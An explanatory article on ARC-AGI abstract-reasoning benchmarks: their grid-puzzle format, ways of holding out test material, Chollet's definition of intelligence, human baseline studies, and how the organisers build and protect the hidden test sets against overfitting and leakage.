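# ARC-style abstract-reasoning benchmarks: what they measure, how their test sets are held out, and what high scores show

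## ARC tasks and the ways a test can be held out

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles that test how well a person or a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The AI researcher François Chollet introduced it in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which defines intelligence as efficiency at learning new skills. The collection is now called ARC-AGI (for artificial general intelligence), and a non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation, maintains it and runs competitions on it. Other researchers have built one-dimensional and simplified versions, as well as programs that generate thousands of new puzzles.

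Until 2024 machines did badly on these puzzles, most of which people find easy. By the end of 2026 the best systems could solve most puzzles of the original kind, and researchers now argue about what a system has learned when it solves them. Much of that argument depends on how the test puzzles differ from those in the system's training data.

### The task format

Each puzzle is called a *task*. It contains several *demonstration pairs*, each an input grid with its correct output grid, and one or more *test inputs* whose outputs the solver doesn't see. The same *rule* turns every input grid in the task into its output grid, and the solver has to infer that rule from the demonstrations and produce the missing outputs.

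*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) gives the current specification. A grid is a rectangle of at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell takes one of ten values, which people see as colours. A task has at least two demonstration pairs (the median is three). The solver gets two attempts at each test input. Chollet's original rules allowed three, to leave room for slightly ambiguous tasks and mistakes in entering the answer. Most grids are far smaller than the maximum, and the median grid in the 2019 set was 9 cells high and 10 wide.

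The solver builds the output grid from scratch and must choose its height and width. The usual measure is *exact-match accuracy*, the share of test grids in which every cell is right, so a full-size grid with 899 of its 900 cells right earns no credit. Partial credit would reward systems for copying the input, because many rules leave most of the grid unchanged.

ARC tasks assume what psychologists call Core Knowledge, meaning concepts such as objects, numbers and simple geometry that people acquire in early childhood. They require no knowledge of language or facts about the world.

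### A small task, worked through

Here is an invented task on 3 by 3 grids. B is blue, R is red, Y is yellow, and a dot is a black background cell.

```
Pair 1             Pair 2             Pair 3             Test
B . .    . . B     . B .    . . .     . . .    R R .     . Y Y    ? ? ?
. . .  > . . .     . . .  > . . B     R . .  > R . .     . . .  > ? ? ?
. . .    . . .     . . .    . . .     R R .    . . .     B . .    ? ? ?
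```

In Pair 1, the blue cell moves from the top left corner to the top right, which could be a mirror flip, a shift of two columns to the right, or a quarter turn clockwise. In Pair 2, the blue cell moves from the middle of the top row to the middle of the right-hand column. Of these, only the quarter turn fits, because a mirror flip would leave the cell where it was and a shift of two columns would push it off the grid. The quarter turn also fits Pair 3, which has a three-cell red shape, so the rule does not seem to depend on blue.

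Applied to the test input, the quarter turn swings the two yellow cells down into the right-hand column and carries the blue cell up to the top left:

```
B . .
. . Y
. . Y
```

No demonstration contains yellow, so the solver is guessing that yellow turns the way blue and red do. The rule "turn everything except yellow cells" fits all three pairs just as well. In every ARC task, more than one rule fits the few examples, so the solver has to choose the one a person would find natural.

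Language models usually receive the task as text. In the format that ARC Prize documents for competitors, a grid is a list of rows and each row is a list of integers. By the usual convention 0 is black, 1 blue, 2 red and 4 yellow, so the same task reads:

```
{"train": [
   {"input":  [[1,0,0],[0,0,0],[0,0,0]],
    "output": [[0,0,1],[0,0,0],[0,0,0]]},
   {"input":  [[0,1,0],[0,0,0],[0,0,0]],
    "output": [[0,0,0],[0,0,1],[0,0,0]]},
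   {"input":  [[0,0,0],[2,0,0],[2,2,0]],
    "output": [[2,2,0],[2,0,0],[0,0,0]]}],
 "test": [
   {"input":  [[0,4,4],[0,0,0],[1,0,0]]}]}
```

The correct reply is `[[1,0,0],[0,0,4],[0,0,4]]`. (The label "train" is a little unfortunate. It marks the demonstration pairs of this one task and has nothing to do with the data that trained the model.)

Writing a grid as text makes it harder to see which cells touch. In the test input, the two yellow cells touch, and the two 4s are next to each other in the string. In the answer, the cells still touch, one above the other, but two zeros separate the 4s. On a grid 30 cells wide, 29 numbers would separate them. The text can also be long, since three demonstration pairs and a test input at the full size of 30 by 30 contain 6,300 numbers.

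### The three versions

Chollet published ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format and harder rules. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, set out to write tasks in which several rules act at once. In one of them, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects, and fit each object into the hole that has its shape. ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaces the pairs of grids with small turn-based games whose players get no instructions and no stated goal (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). Researchers call the first two versions static to distinguish them from the games.

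### Four things a designer can hold out

A *held-out* test consists of material that the system did not train on. A designer has at least four choices for what should be new.

A toy family of rules illustrates the differences. Its rules are built from three kinds of *primitive*, or basic transformation. A shift moves the whole picture by one row or column, and anything that passes the edge disappears. A rotation turns the picture by 90 degrees. A recolouring changes every cell of one colour to another. A rule that combines two or more primitives is a *composition*.

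| Held out | Training contains | The test contains |
|---|---|---|
| New grids for a known rule | The clockwise quarter turn, on thousands of grids | The same quarter turn, on other grids |
| New rules from the same source | 60 of the 72 ways to change one non-black colour into another | The remaining 12 |
| New combinations of known primitives | Shifts, rotations and recolourings, one at a time | Shift right, then quarter turn |
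| New primitives | Shifts, rotations and recolourings, alone and combined | Mirror flip |

Holding out **new grids** catches a solver that has stored answers. In *ARC-GEN*, Moffitt (2025) wrote a generator for each of the 400 training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Each generator is a short program that makes new input and output grids under its task's rule. In one task, the input shows three pink rectangles on a cyan background, and the output adds a green border around each and fills any holes with yellow. The generator for this task picks the rectangles' sizes and positions at random, discards any draw in which they overlap, and produces both grids. A Google programming contest then asked for the shortest program that solved each task, and it checked entries on 100,000 samples from the generators so that programs that only stored the published outputs would fail.

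With **new rules from the same source**, the test rules are new, but the process that produced them also produced the training rules. A generator that picks colour changes at random, for example, could just as easily have put any of the 12 test recolourings into training. In ARC itself, the source is a group of people who write puzzles, and the new items are whole tasks from that group.

In an *in-distribution split*, the same process produces the training set and the test set, and only the items are new. Papers use the term whether the new items are grids or rules, although these are very different tests.

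A *compositionally held-out split* is the case of **new combinations**. Every primitive in the test occurs in training, while the combination does not. The ability it probes is *systematic generalization*, the understanding of new combinations of parts one already knows. Here are the toy primitives at work on one shape:

```
Input    Shift     Quarter   Shift,       Turn,        Mirror
         right     turn      then turn    then shift   flip
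B . .    . B .     B B B     . . .        . B B        . . B
B . .    . B .     B . .     B B B        . B .        . . B
B B .    . B B     . . .     B . .        . . .        . B B
```

The order of the shift and the turn matters, because if the turn comes first, the shift pushes one blue cell off the edge. Other pairs are less useful to a test designer. Shift and recolour give the same result in either order, so a test on one order isn't held out if training contained the other. Two quarter turns make a half turn, which training may already include as a single rule. Even "shift right, then turn" is the same function as "turn, then shift down".

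These coincidences can leave a test with almost no new items. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, built a family of thirty grid operations and held out 212 ordered pairs of them. Both operations in each pair appeared in training, but the pair itself did not. Capone then found that only 6 of the 212 pairs computed a transformation that training had not already presented in some form, partly because operations merge as described above and partly because the training procedure also rotated, reflected and recoloured its examples. Capone ended up testing on 300 combinations of three operations, of which 100 were new.

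The mirror flip is an example of a **new primitive**. No sequence of shifts, quarter turns and recolourings turns the shape above into its mirror image (the two are the L-piece and the J-piece of Tetris). A solver that has mastered these three known primitives, and every way to combine them, still lacks the flip.

The official ARC sets don't fit neatly into this scheme. Every task is unique and the training and test tasks are disjoint, so at least the rules are held out. Whether anything more is held out is hard to say, because Chollet deliberately left the space of possible tasks without a formal definition. Without a list of primitives, nobody can verify that all the parts of a test task occur in training. ARC-AGI-2 contains a lot of composition in the loose sense, but it is not a compositionally held-out split. Such a split requires an artificial family of tasks with a fixed list of parts.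 *Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), for example, builds one from shifts, rotations, reflections, extensions and colour changes.

### Why success on one test does not carry over to the next

A system trained on the toy primitives one at a time can pass a test on new grids by learning three kinds of procedure and how to recognise which one the demonstrations show. This is real learning, since the system applies its procedures correctly to grids it has never seen. But none of those procedures is "shift right, then turn". If the system picks the closest one, it will turn the shape correctly but put it in the wrong row. To get the grid right, it must be able to apply one procedure to the output of another. That ability doesn't help with the mirror flip, which is not among the procedures it learned.

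Success on new grids can also depend on their size. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, trained three small models on generated tasks with grids of at most 15 by 15 cells, then tested them on new grids under the same rules. Their best model scored 68.5% on small test grids and 24.3% on grids larger than 16 by 16. New grids therefore count as in-distribution only if they come from the same size range as the training grids. The drop was smaller in the other direction. When trained on large grids, the same model scored 65% on large grids and 51.4% on small ones.

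The same researchers also tested their models on the original ARC-AGI evaluation tasks, where the rules are new. The best model scored 54.4% on new grids for familiar rules but only 3.5% on these tasks, even at its peak over many checkpoints (saved stages of training). Some of that drop is because the ARC-AGI tasks are also harder. The models are small and far weaker than the systems that now top the ARC leaderboards, so the results are little evidence of how high a score can go. They do show that a model's score on familiar rules can be a poor guide to its score on new ones.

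Fehr and Torr (2026), in *On-the-fly Weight Generation*, put one design through three of the four tests. They worked with ARC-1D, a relative of ARC in which each grid is a single row of coloured cells, and used 14 of its transformations. Their system looks at three demonstration pairs and writes out the weights of a tiny separate network, which then handles the test input. In one variant the system also received a label naming the transformation. In the other it had only the demonstrations. The figures are exact-match accuracy:

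| Test | With label | Demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs, known transformations | 93.0% | 57.4% |
| Ten unseen combinations of known transformations | 0.05% | 1.0% |
| Transformations absent from training | 0.3% | 9.1% |

For the last row, Fehr and Torr left out one transformation at a time and retrained on the other 13. The retrained systems scored 97.0% with the label and 64.7% without it on the 13 transformations used in training.

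The label raises the score on known transformations by more than 30 points and lowers it on everything else, which is about what one would expect if the label helps the system choose among transformations it already knows. The near-zero scores also leave out a good deal of partial success. Without the label, the system got 75.5% of individual cells right on the unseen combinations and 81.9% on the unseen transformations, though copying the input would get some of those cells right.

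The four kinds of hold-out did not get steadily harder for Fehr and Torr's system, which did better on entirely new transformations than on new combinations of old ones. Part of the reason may be that several ARC-1D categories are very similar, differing, for instance, only in how many cells a block moves. For a system trained on moves of one and three cells, a move of two is closer to a new recolouring than to a mirror flip, even though the designers have nominally held out the whole transformation.

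## What the tests are meant to measure, and how people do on them

A system can do well on rules it already knows and fail on new ones, as Fehr and Torr's did. Chollet designed ARC to test for that kind of gap. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he complains that AI researchers keep measuring skill at particular tasks and mistaking it for progress towards intelligence.

His main example is chess. In the 1970s many researchers thought that a machine would need planning, learning and most of rational thought to beat the best players, because people use all of these when they play. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the best player in the world, by searching through moves. Neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it was much use outside similar board games. People have to learn chess, so a strong human player is probably good at learning. The same inference fails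 for a machine, because its skill may have come from something other than learning.

Skill can come from knowledge that the developer builds in. An engineer can work out the solution to an IQ-test puzzle and write a program that produces it, but then the engineer did all the thinking. Skill can also come from data. Chollet imagines a table that stores past situations with the right response to each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, this table could master any video game, but it would be no better at handling situations unlike those in its data. He sees something similar in OpenAI Five, a system that learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players. Within days of it being opened to the public, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it.

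Chollet's phrase for this is that unlimited knowledge or data lets developers "buy" skill.

### Intelligence as a rate

If skill can be bought, a measure of intelligence has to take account of the price. Chollet defines a system's intelligence as the efficiency with which it turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. With most of the subscripts removed, his formula is:

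```
I  =  average over tasks of  [ w × θ × Σ ( p × GD / (P + E) ) ]
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | The intelligence of one system over a chosen range of tasks |
| w | The value placed on being good at this task |
| θ | The level of skill that counts as solving the task |
| Σ, p | A sum over every course of training that gets the system to level θ, each weighted by its probability p |
| GD | Generalization difficulty, from 0 to 1: how much of the solution the training data and the system's starting state leave open |
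| P | Priors, from 0 to 1: how much of the solution the system contains before training |
| E | Experience: how much relevant, new information the system receives in training |

GD, P and E are all fractions of the length of the solution, meaning the shortest program that solves the task. (Chollet's verbal definition of GD calls it the part of the solution that training "explains", but his equation gives the part left over.)

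"On the Measure of Intelligence" illustrates generalization difficulty with points on a line. The training points are −0.75, labeled False, and 0.15, labeled True. The rule "True if x is greater than 0" fits both and is about as short as a rule can be, but it mislabels the test point, −0.1, which is True. A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Generalization difficulty is high when the shortest program that fits the training data needs a lot of rewriting before it works on the test.

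Here is an example of the formula with invented numbers. Suppose the solution to a task is 1,000 bits long, and two systems start with 100 of those bits built in, so P is 0.1 for both. The training data leave 400 bits open, so GD is 0.4. The first system learns what it can from the data in one pass, with E at 0.5, and its ratio is 0.4 / 0.6, or about 0.67. The second has to see the same information several times to learn it. Each useful repetition adds to E, which comes to 1.1, and the ratio falls to 0.33. A third system starts with 900 bits built in. GD can then be at most 0.1, so the ratio can't exceed 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11, however well the system performs.

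Nobody can calculate I exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Chollet did not calculate it for ARC, and he listed the lack of any measure of generalization first among the benchmark's weaknesses. ARC instead uses the formula to guide its design. It fixes the prior knowledge by listing it, limits experience by giving only a few demonstration pairs, and makes every task new. An ARC score therefore measures skill under those conditions, and two systems with the same score may have needed very different amounts of data and built-in knowledge to reach it.

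Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at acquiring skills, but he doesn't claim that this is the only valid definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) is a dialogue in which one speaker doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to such efficiency, but accepts that the efficiency is one sign of intelligence. The argument for ARC depends only on this weaker claim.

### New to the system, and new to its developer

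Chollet grades generalization by how much new situations differ from earlier ones. *Local* generalization is handling new examples of a known task, such as when a program trained on photographs of cats and dogs sorts new photographs. *Broad* generalization covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the system's creators did not foresee. His example is a household robot that can walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. *Extreme* generalization is handling entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 he knew of no example outside biology. ARC aims to test broad generalization, whereas new grids for a known rule would test only local generalization.

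Chollet also wants the tasks to be new to both the system and its developer. With an ordinary held-out test, the developer may know exactly what kind of item to expect and may have built the system to suit. Chollet calls the ability to handle tasks that neither has met *developer-aware generalization*, which in effect treats the developer as part of the system being tested.

This is why ARC has hidden tasks and why people wrote most of them by hand. If one program generated all the tasks, a competitor could figure out how it worked or use it to produce unlimited practice tasks. Chollet makes this criticism of video-game benchmarks that test a system on new levels from a generator the system's developers can already run.

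### Core Knowledge

Every test assumes some knowledge, and Chollet's rule is that the designer should say what it is. He takes human beings as the reference point without supposing that their intelligence is universal. People are very good at finding a short route through a modest number of points on a map, for instance, but when the goal is the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest known procedures. A test that is fair to both people and machines should therefore assume only what people start with. For that he turned to the theory of Core Knowledge from developmental psychology, which has four parts:

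- **Objects.** Things hold together, persist when something hides them, and affect each other by contact. In ARC, a solver may have to see a patch of touching cells as one object, or slide a shape until it hits another.
- **Goals.** Some things act with a purpose. ARC grids do not move, but a person may find it natural to see a line as heading for a target and turning at obstacles. Chollet thinks this knowledge is helpful for ARC and perhaps not strictly necessary.
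- **Numbers.** People can count, compare, sort, add and subtract small quantities. Those in ARC stay below about ten.
- **Geometry and topology.** This covers lines, symmetry, rotation, scaling, copying, and being inside or outside a boundary.

The tests exclude learned symbols such as arrows. *ARC-AGI-3* is more explicit and rules out digits, letters, recognisable pictures of things like keys or flowers, and conventions such as green for "go".

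### What people score

Early evidence that people can solve ARC tasks was limited. Chollet reported in 2019 that at least one of three high-IQ people had solved each task. Chollet and colleagues reported that two people scored 97% and 98% on the private ARC-AGI-1 tasks and together solved all of them. These results show that the tasks are solvable, but two testers are too few to show how people in general would do.

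LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, supplied a much larger sample. They recruited 1,729 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay, and covered all 800 public tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Most participants received five tasks chosen at random. They had three attempts at each, learned after each attempt only whether it was right, and had no time limit per task. The pay was $10, with a possible bonus of $1. Between ten and twelve people, on average, tried each task. The results are percentages of tasks:

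| Tasks and attempts allowed | Average person | Solved by at least one person |
|---|---|---|
| Training, one attempt | 59.9% | 96.8% |
| Training, three attempts | 76.2% | 98.8% |
| Evaluation, one attempt | 47.8% | 95.8% |
| Evaluation, two attempts | 60.2% | 97.8% |
| Evaluation, three attempts | 64.2% | 98.8% |

Both columns come from the same people doing the same tasks, and much of the gap between them is arithmetic. If only three people in ten can solve a task, a random group of ten will include at least one solver about 97% of the time, so a task can count as solvable by humans even though most people fail it.

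LeGris and colleagues separate performance, which is what people do in a particular setting, from competence, which is what they can do in principle. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) applies the same distinction to people and models on ConceptARC, another relative of ARC. LeGris and colleagues describe their averages as the typical result for a paid internet worker at the study's rate of pay. Of the 946 people who worked on the evaluation tasks, 242 left before finishing. The average would be 55.9% if they had failed everything they skipped and 68.9% if they had solved it all. A third of the 946 solved every task they tried, and a sixth solved none.

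The 64% can't be compared directly with the testers' 97% and 98%, because the tasks were different. Chollet and colleagues write in *ARC-AGI-2* that the public evaluation tasks have generally turned out easier than the private ones, so the average online worker might well score below 64% on the private set.

### Why ARC-AGI-2 is "100% solvable"

For ARC-AGI-2, Chollet and colleagues, the organisers, ran their own study, testing 407 people in a conference room in 90-minute sessions. Participants received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each task they solved. A candidate task went forward only if at least two people, working independently, each solved at least one of its test inputs within their first two attempts. Between two and ten people tried each task that the organisers kept.

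The statement that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 describes how the organisers chose the tasks, because they removed any candidate that too few people could solve. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 technical report* mentions that the rejected candidates include a collection of very hard tasks, which might one day form an "Extreme" version. The rule successfully removes puzzles that only their author understands, but one person shouldn't be expected to score 100%.

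Estimates of people's average score on ARC-AGI-2 vary. People solved 62% of the test inputs they attempted across all candidate tasks, including the rejected ones. For the selected tasks, the figure was 66% when the organisers pooled all attempts and 75% when they aggregated by task. Johnivan (2025), in *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 'Significantly Raises the Bar for AI'*, reported an average of 60% at the launch. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the organisers' paper implies about 53%.

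The post also describes a problem with the incentives. Participants had 90 minutes and earned $5 per solved task, so they did best by skipping the hard ones. The organisers counted a task as attempted if someone looked at it for more than five seconds, so skipping it after that counted as a failure. This probably makes the average lower than it would be if people had tried hard at every task.

Whether a system scores above humans depends on the human baseline. Google's Gemini Deep Think reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2, above all of these averages but below the 100% that the official leaderboard lists for its human panel. The 100% figure is the right comparison for judging whether any task is beyond human ability. To support a claim that a system outperforms a typical person, the average is the right comparison, provided it covers the same tasks with the same number of attempts.

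The times people take are also hard to compare. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an average of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task, but the ARC-AGI-2 paper gives an average of 2.7 minutes. In H-ARC, people spent well over four minutes per attempt on the training tasks, much of it drawing the answer cell by cell. When LeGris and colleagues counted only long pauses during successful attempts, they got 66 seconds for training tasks and 97 seconds for evaluation tasks.

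### How people infer rules, and how they go wrong

Most participants in H-ARC saw only five tasks, too few to show whether people get better with practice. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave each person up to 75 tasks. Their collection, CogARC, consists of ARC-AGI-1 training tasks in which the output grid has the same size as the input. Forty people took the test under video supervision and solved 89.5% of the problems within three attempts. In a second, online experiment, 220 people averaged 80.1%, with individual scores from 13.7% to 100%. The second average is somewhat inflated because the study excluded anyone who solved ten problems or fewer.

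Over the two-hour session, the online participants started drawing their answers sooner but became slightly less accurate. Chollet had predicted in 2019 that practice on the public tasks would not improve people's scores, and noted that this needed testing. The CogARC result fits his prediction but doesn't settle the question, because tiredness could have hidden a small gain from practice.

The difficulty of a problem was almost unrelated to the size of its grid, the number of colours or the number of cells to change. It correlated with the complexity of the rule, as rated by independent judges (0.61), and with how long people studied the examples before they began to draw (0.69). This is good evidence that, for people, the hard part of an ARC task is finding the rule. The evidence covers only tasks where the grid keeps its size, so people never had to work out new dimensions.

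People who got a problem wrong often gave the same wrong answer. In one problem, the solver had to complete a rotating pattern by adding a red segment. On the first attempt, 54 people got it right, while 71 gave one of the same three wrong grids. People who made these mistakes often drew them as directly as others drew the correct answer, which suggests that they were following a rule rather than guessing.

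The CogARC errors show that people share preferences among the rules that could fit a set of demonstrations, and that these preferences don't always lead to the rule the puzzle's author intended. Some errors, though, came from rules that did not strictly match the examples. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) studies the same question using the H-ARC data. It covers 6,261 different wrong grids, filtered to favour errors of understanding over slips in drawing, and tries to write a program that reproduces each one. Several candidate programs typically explain the same grid, so even a person's exact answer is often not enough to identify the rule they used.

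### Are the priors Chollet's own?

Chollet chose the list of priors, and he and his collaborators wrote puzzles meant to require only those priors. A critic can reasonably ask whether the tests measure general reasoning or a knack for guessing what this group finds natural. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not settled what knowledge is innate, and that ARC may not capture it well.

People recruited online, with only a short tutorial as training, collectively solved nearly all the public tasks, so the puzzles can't depend much on their author's own way of thinking. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, people's performance had no clear statistical relationship with their occupation or their experience in programming, mathematics or puzzles.

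*ARCANA* (2026) is a set of 200 analogy tasks that deliberately go beyond Core Knowledge, so acquired knowledge affects how people do. One task depends on Kepler's second law, the law that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Only one of six participants knew the law and solved the task.

But all these participants were adults who could use a computer. Ahn and colleagues' online sample had 15 years of education on average, and nearly all were native English speakers. Such people share much more than what they knew at age four. They have all seen tables, diagrams and video games, so a study of them can't show whether the puzzles depend on that knowledge. The selection rule for ARC-AGI-2 has the same limit, because it filters out one author's oddities but not what all the testers learned from their culture. The evidence therefore better supports the claim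 that the puzzles rely on priors educated adults share than the claim that they rely on innate priors.

Chollet wrote that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not be compared on it. A large language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing and code, which covers far more than Core Knowledge. Such a model could still be compared under the formula, which counts only knowledge relevant to the task. Facts about history, for example, don't help with rotating a shape. But a model's training data may also contain material that does help, such as thousands of similar puzzles, so this has to be checked for each system.

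### Are coloured grids too narrow?

The other objection is that the tasks, though fair, may not cover much of what people mean by abstraction. In *Neural networks for abstraction and reasoning*, Bober-Irizar and Banerjee (2024) defend the format by comparing it with the problems Mikhail Bongard published in 1967. Each Bongard problem shows two groups of drawings, such as closed shapes and open shapes, and the solver has to say what distinguishes them. Somebody then has to judge whether the description is right, which is slow and subjective. With ARC, a computer checks the answer by comparing two grids. The grids also remove the need to recognise shapes in a picture, so a failure is more likely to be a failure of reasoning.

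These are good reasons to prefer grids, but they don't show that grid puzzles are a broad sample of abstraction, and the weaknesses Chollet listed in 2019 suggest some doubt about it. He noted that ARC had only 1,000 tasks, with possible overlap between their concepts, and that all-or-nothing scoring on a fixed question is far from how people solve real problems, by trying something and seeing what happens. He suggested letting the solver ask for new test inputs and counting how much feedback it needed before it was reliably right. *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges the limited scope of the first two versions, describing them as tests of inferring rules from static pairs. The third version was built to add exploration, choosing goals and planning.

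The narrowness would matter less if scores on the grids predicted ability elsewhere. Chollet acknowledged that nobody had established this for ARC. He cited evidence that people's scores on similar intelligence tests predict their success in other mental work, but he had also argued about chess that a skill may not show the same thing about a machine as it does about a person. The same argument applies to ARC unless its limits on prior knowledge and practice hold for the machines that take it. Chollet called his hopes for the benchmark "highly speculative", and thought they were especially likely to fail if it turned out to have "unforeseen vulnerabilities to unintelligent shortcuts".

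## How the official hidden test sets are built

The first such shortcut appeared within a year. In 2020 Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, ran one on ARC-AGI-1, and the best entries worked mostly by trying huge numbers of candidate programs. The organisers have since built two new versions of the test, partly to fix weaknesses that this contest and later ones exposed.

| Version | Public training | Public evaluation | Semi-private | Private |
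|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 tasks | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 tasks | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | none | 25 games, for demonstration | 55 | 55 |

### What went wrong with ARC-AGI-1

Chollet originally held back 200 tasks, and the contests used 100 of them as their private set. In 2024 the organisers turned the other 100 into a semi-private set for testing commercial models (Favole, Squillero and colleagues, 2026, *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*). ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* lists the semi-private set as a new fourth set.

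*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) describes the first- and second-place programs of 2020. Each had a fixed list of hand-written grid operations and searched for a sequence of them that turned the demonstration inputs into their outputs. It then ran that sequence on the test input. The second-place program had 50 operations, which makes 6.25 million possible sequences of four. It avoided trying them all by using a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most promising sequences.

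The winning entry solved 20% of the private tasks, but when the organisers later pooled all the entries, they found that 49% of the tasks had been solved by at least one of the more than 900 teams, as Chollet and colleagues report in *ARC-AGI-2*. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) concludes that basic program search could have scored 49% as early as 2020, which is a slight overstatement. A single program with every team's operations would often find several sequences that fit the demonstrations but give different answers for the test input, and it would have only a few attempts to pick the right one. Still, search could find a correct answer for roughly half the tasks, so a team could raise its score just by searching more.

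The organisers also reused the same 100 private tasks in four contests between 2020 and 2024, and participants saw their scores as they went along. Chollet and colleagues estimate that participants received about 10,000 scores in this way. Each score reveals very little, but competitors can use it to guide their next change. If a competitor adds only a mirror flip to a program and the score rises from 20 to 21, the competitor learns that a flip helps with some hidden task and can try variations on it. After thousands of such steps, programs can fit those 100 tasks rather well even though nobody has seen them.

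The public and private sets of ARC-AGI-1 also differed in difficulty. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize accepts a gap of up to 10 percentage points between scores on the two sets for this version.

### Harder puzzles

The organisers started work on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2021. Its tasks generally have larger grids, more objects and more concepts than those in ARC-AGI-1. Most ARC-AGI-1 tasks involve a single transformation, such as "objects fall down", while many ARC-AGI-2 tasks combine several.

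Some tasks combine rules in sequence. The solver places an object, and the position and orientation of the next object depend on where that one went, so the solver can hardly get the final grid without working through every step. In other tasks, the rule depends on context. In one, the colour of the shapes' outlines determines which side of the grid the solver stacks them on.

Still others contain their own key. In one public task, coloured blocks with different numbers of holes serve as a legend, and each grey shape takes the colour of the block with the same number of holes, or disappears if there is none. Here is an invented miniature, with R for red, G for green and A for grey:

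```
Legend                     Input         Output
R R R    G G G G G         A A A A       R R R R
R . R    G . G . G         A . . A   >   R . . R
R R R    G G G G G         A A A A       R R R R
```

The grey shape is a different size from both blocks, and its hole is twice as wide as theirs. It turns red because it has one hole. Comparing outlines does not solve the task, because the block stands for a number. ARC Prize (2025) reported at the launch that AI systems looked for symmetries in tasks like this and missed that the symbols meant something.

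To counter brute force, the organisers also removed from the ARC-AGI-2 evaluation sets every task that anyone had solved in the 2020 contest. This explains some of the drop in the score of the 2020 winner's program, from 17% on the ARC-AGI-1 semi-private set to 1.6% on the ARC-AGI-2 one.

### From candidate tasks to three matched sets

Chollet and colleagues describe the process in roughly this order:

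1. Foundation staff and partners wrote new tasks, and the organisers added unused ones left over from earlier versions. They collected more than they needed because they expected to lose many.
2. Members of the public tried the candidates in the study that the previous section described, and a task survived only if at least two people managed it. The study covered 1,848 test grids and 13,405 attempts.
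3. Reviewers compared the surviving tasks by eye and flagged any two that a single program could probably solve. They discussed each flagged pair until no overlapping tasks remained.
4. Tasks that most people found easy went into the public training set.
5. For each remaining task, the organisers calculated the share of people who had fully solved it. They then divided the tasks into public, semi-private and private sets whose average human scores differed by at most one percentage point.
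6. Two independent testers completed every task in all three sets. Along the way the organisers found a few wrong cells in demonstration pairs, which had not stopped people from solving the tasks, and corrected them.

The public training set of ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 tasks. The official repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, contains that many task files, and the organisers' dataset table agrees. In their report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues incorrectly give the size as 400 tasks taken over from ARC-AGI-1, apparently using the size of the ARC-AGI-1 training set. In *Continual-ARC*, Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) traced where the tasks came from and found that 767 are from ARC-AGI-1 and 233 are new.

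ARC-AGI-1 had only 400 training tasks, so at least 367 of the 767 ARC-AGI-1 tasks in the ARC-AGI-2 training set were once evaluation tasks. A system trained on that set and then scored on the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set is therefore tested largely on its own training data.

### How well the sets match

ARC Prize describes the three evaluation sets as "independent and identically distributed", meaning they should behave like random draws from a single pool of tasks. Chollet and colleagues write on the dataset page that a system's scores on any two sets should differ by less than a point, unless someone has overfitted the system (tuned it to particular tasks).

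The organisers did not assign tasks to the sets at random. They gave the hidden sets priority for newly written tasks and left tasks that had already been public in the public set. According to Lenton and colleagues, six of the 120 public evaluation tasks had already been public. Even if two sets have the same average human score, they can differ in difficulty for a machine, especially one that has already trained on some of the older tasks.

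The human measurements are also too coarse to guarantee a match within one point. Between two and ten people tried each task. With six people per task and a 70% success rate, chance alone would make the average for a set of 120 tasks uncertain by about 1.7 points. The sets' true human averages are probably close, and certainly closer than those of ARC-AGI-1, but they could easily differ by two or three points.

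### Why one hidden set is only semi-private

AI companies rarely share the weights of their best models, so the organisers have to test these models by sending every task through the company's programming interface (API). The company receives the demonstration pairs and the test inputs. The organisers keep the correct outputs, but anyone who has the rest of the task can work them out. If the company logs the requests, the tasks could end up in the training data of its next model, even unintentionally.

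ARC Prize tests providers' models on the semi-private set to avoid exposing the private set to leaks. It requires every provider it tests to agree to retain none of the data, and signs confidentiality agreements where they apply. It turns off web search because a model's search query could expose a task on the open web. It also tests models on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 without a harness (the software around a model that stores notes and runs tools), so a model gets the task and returns a grid.

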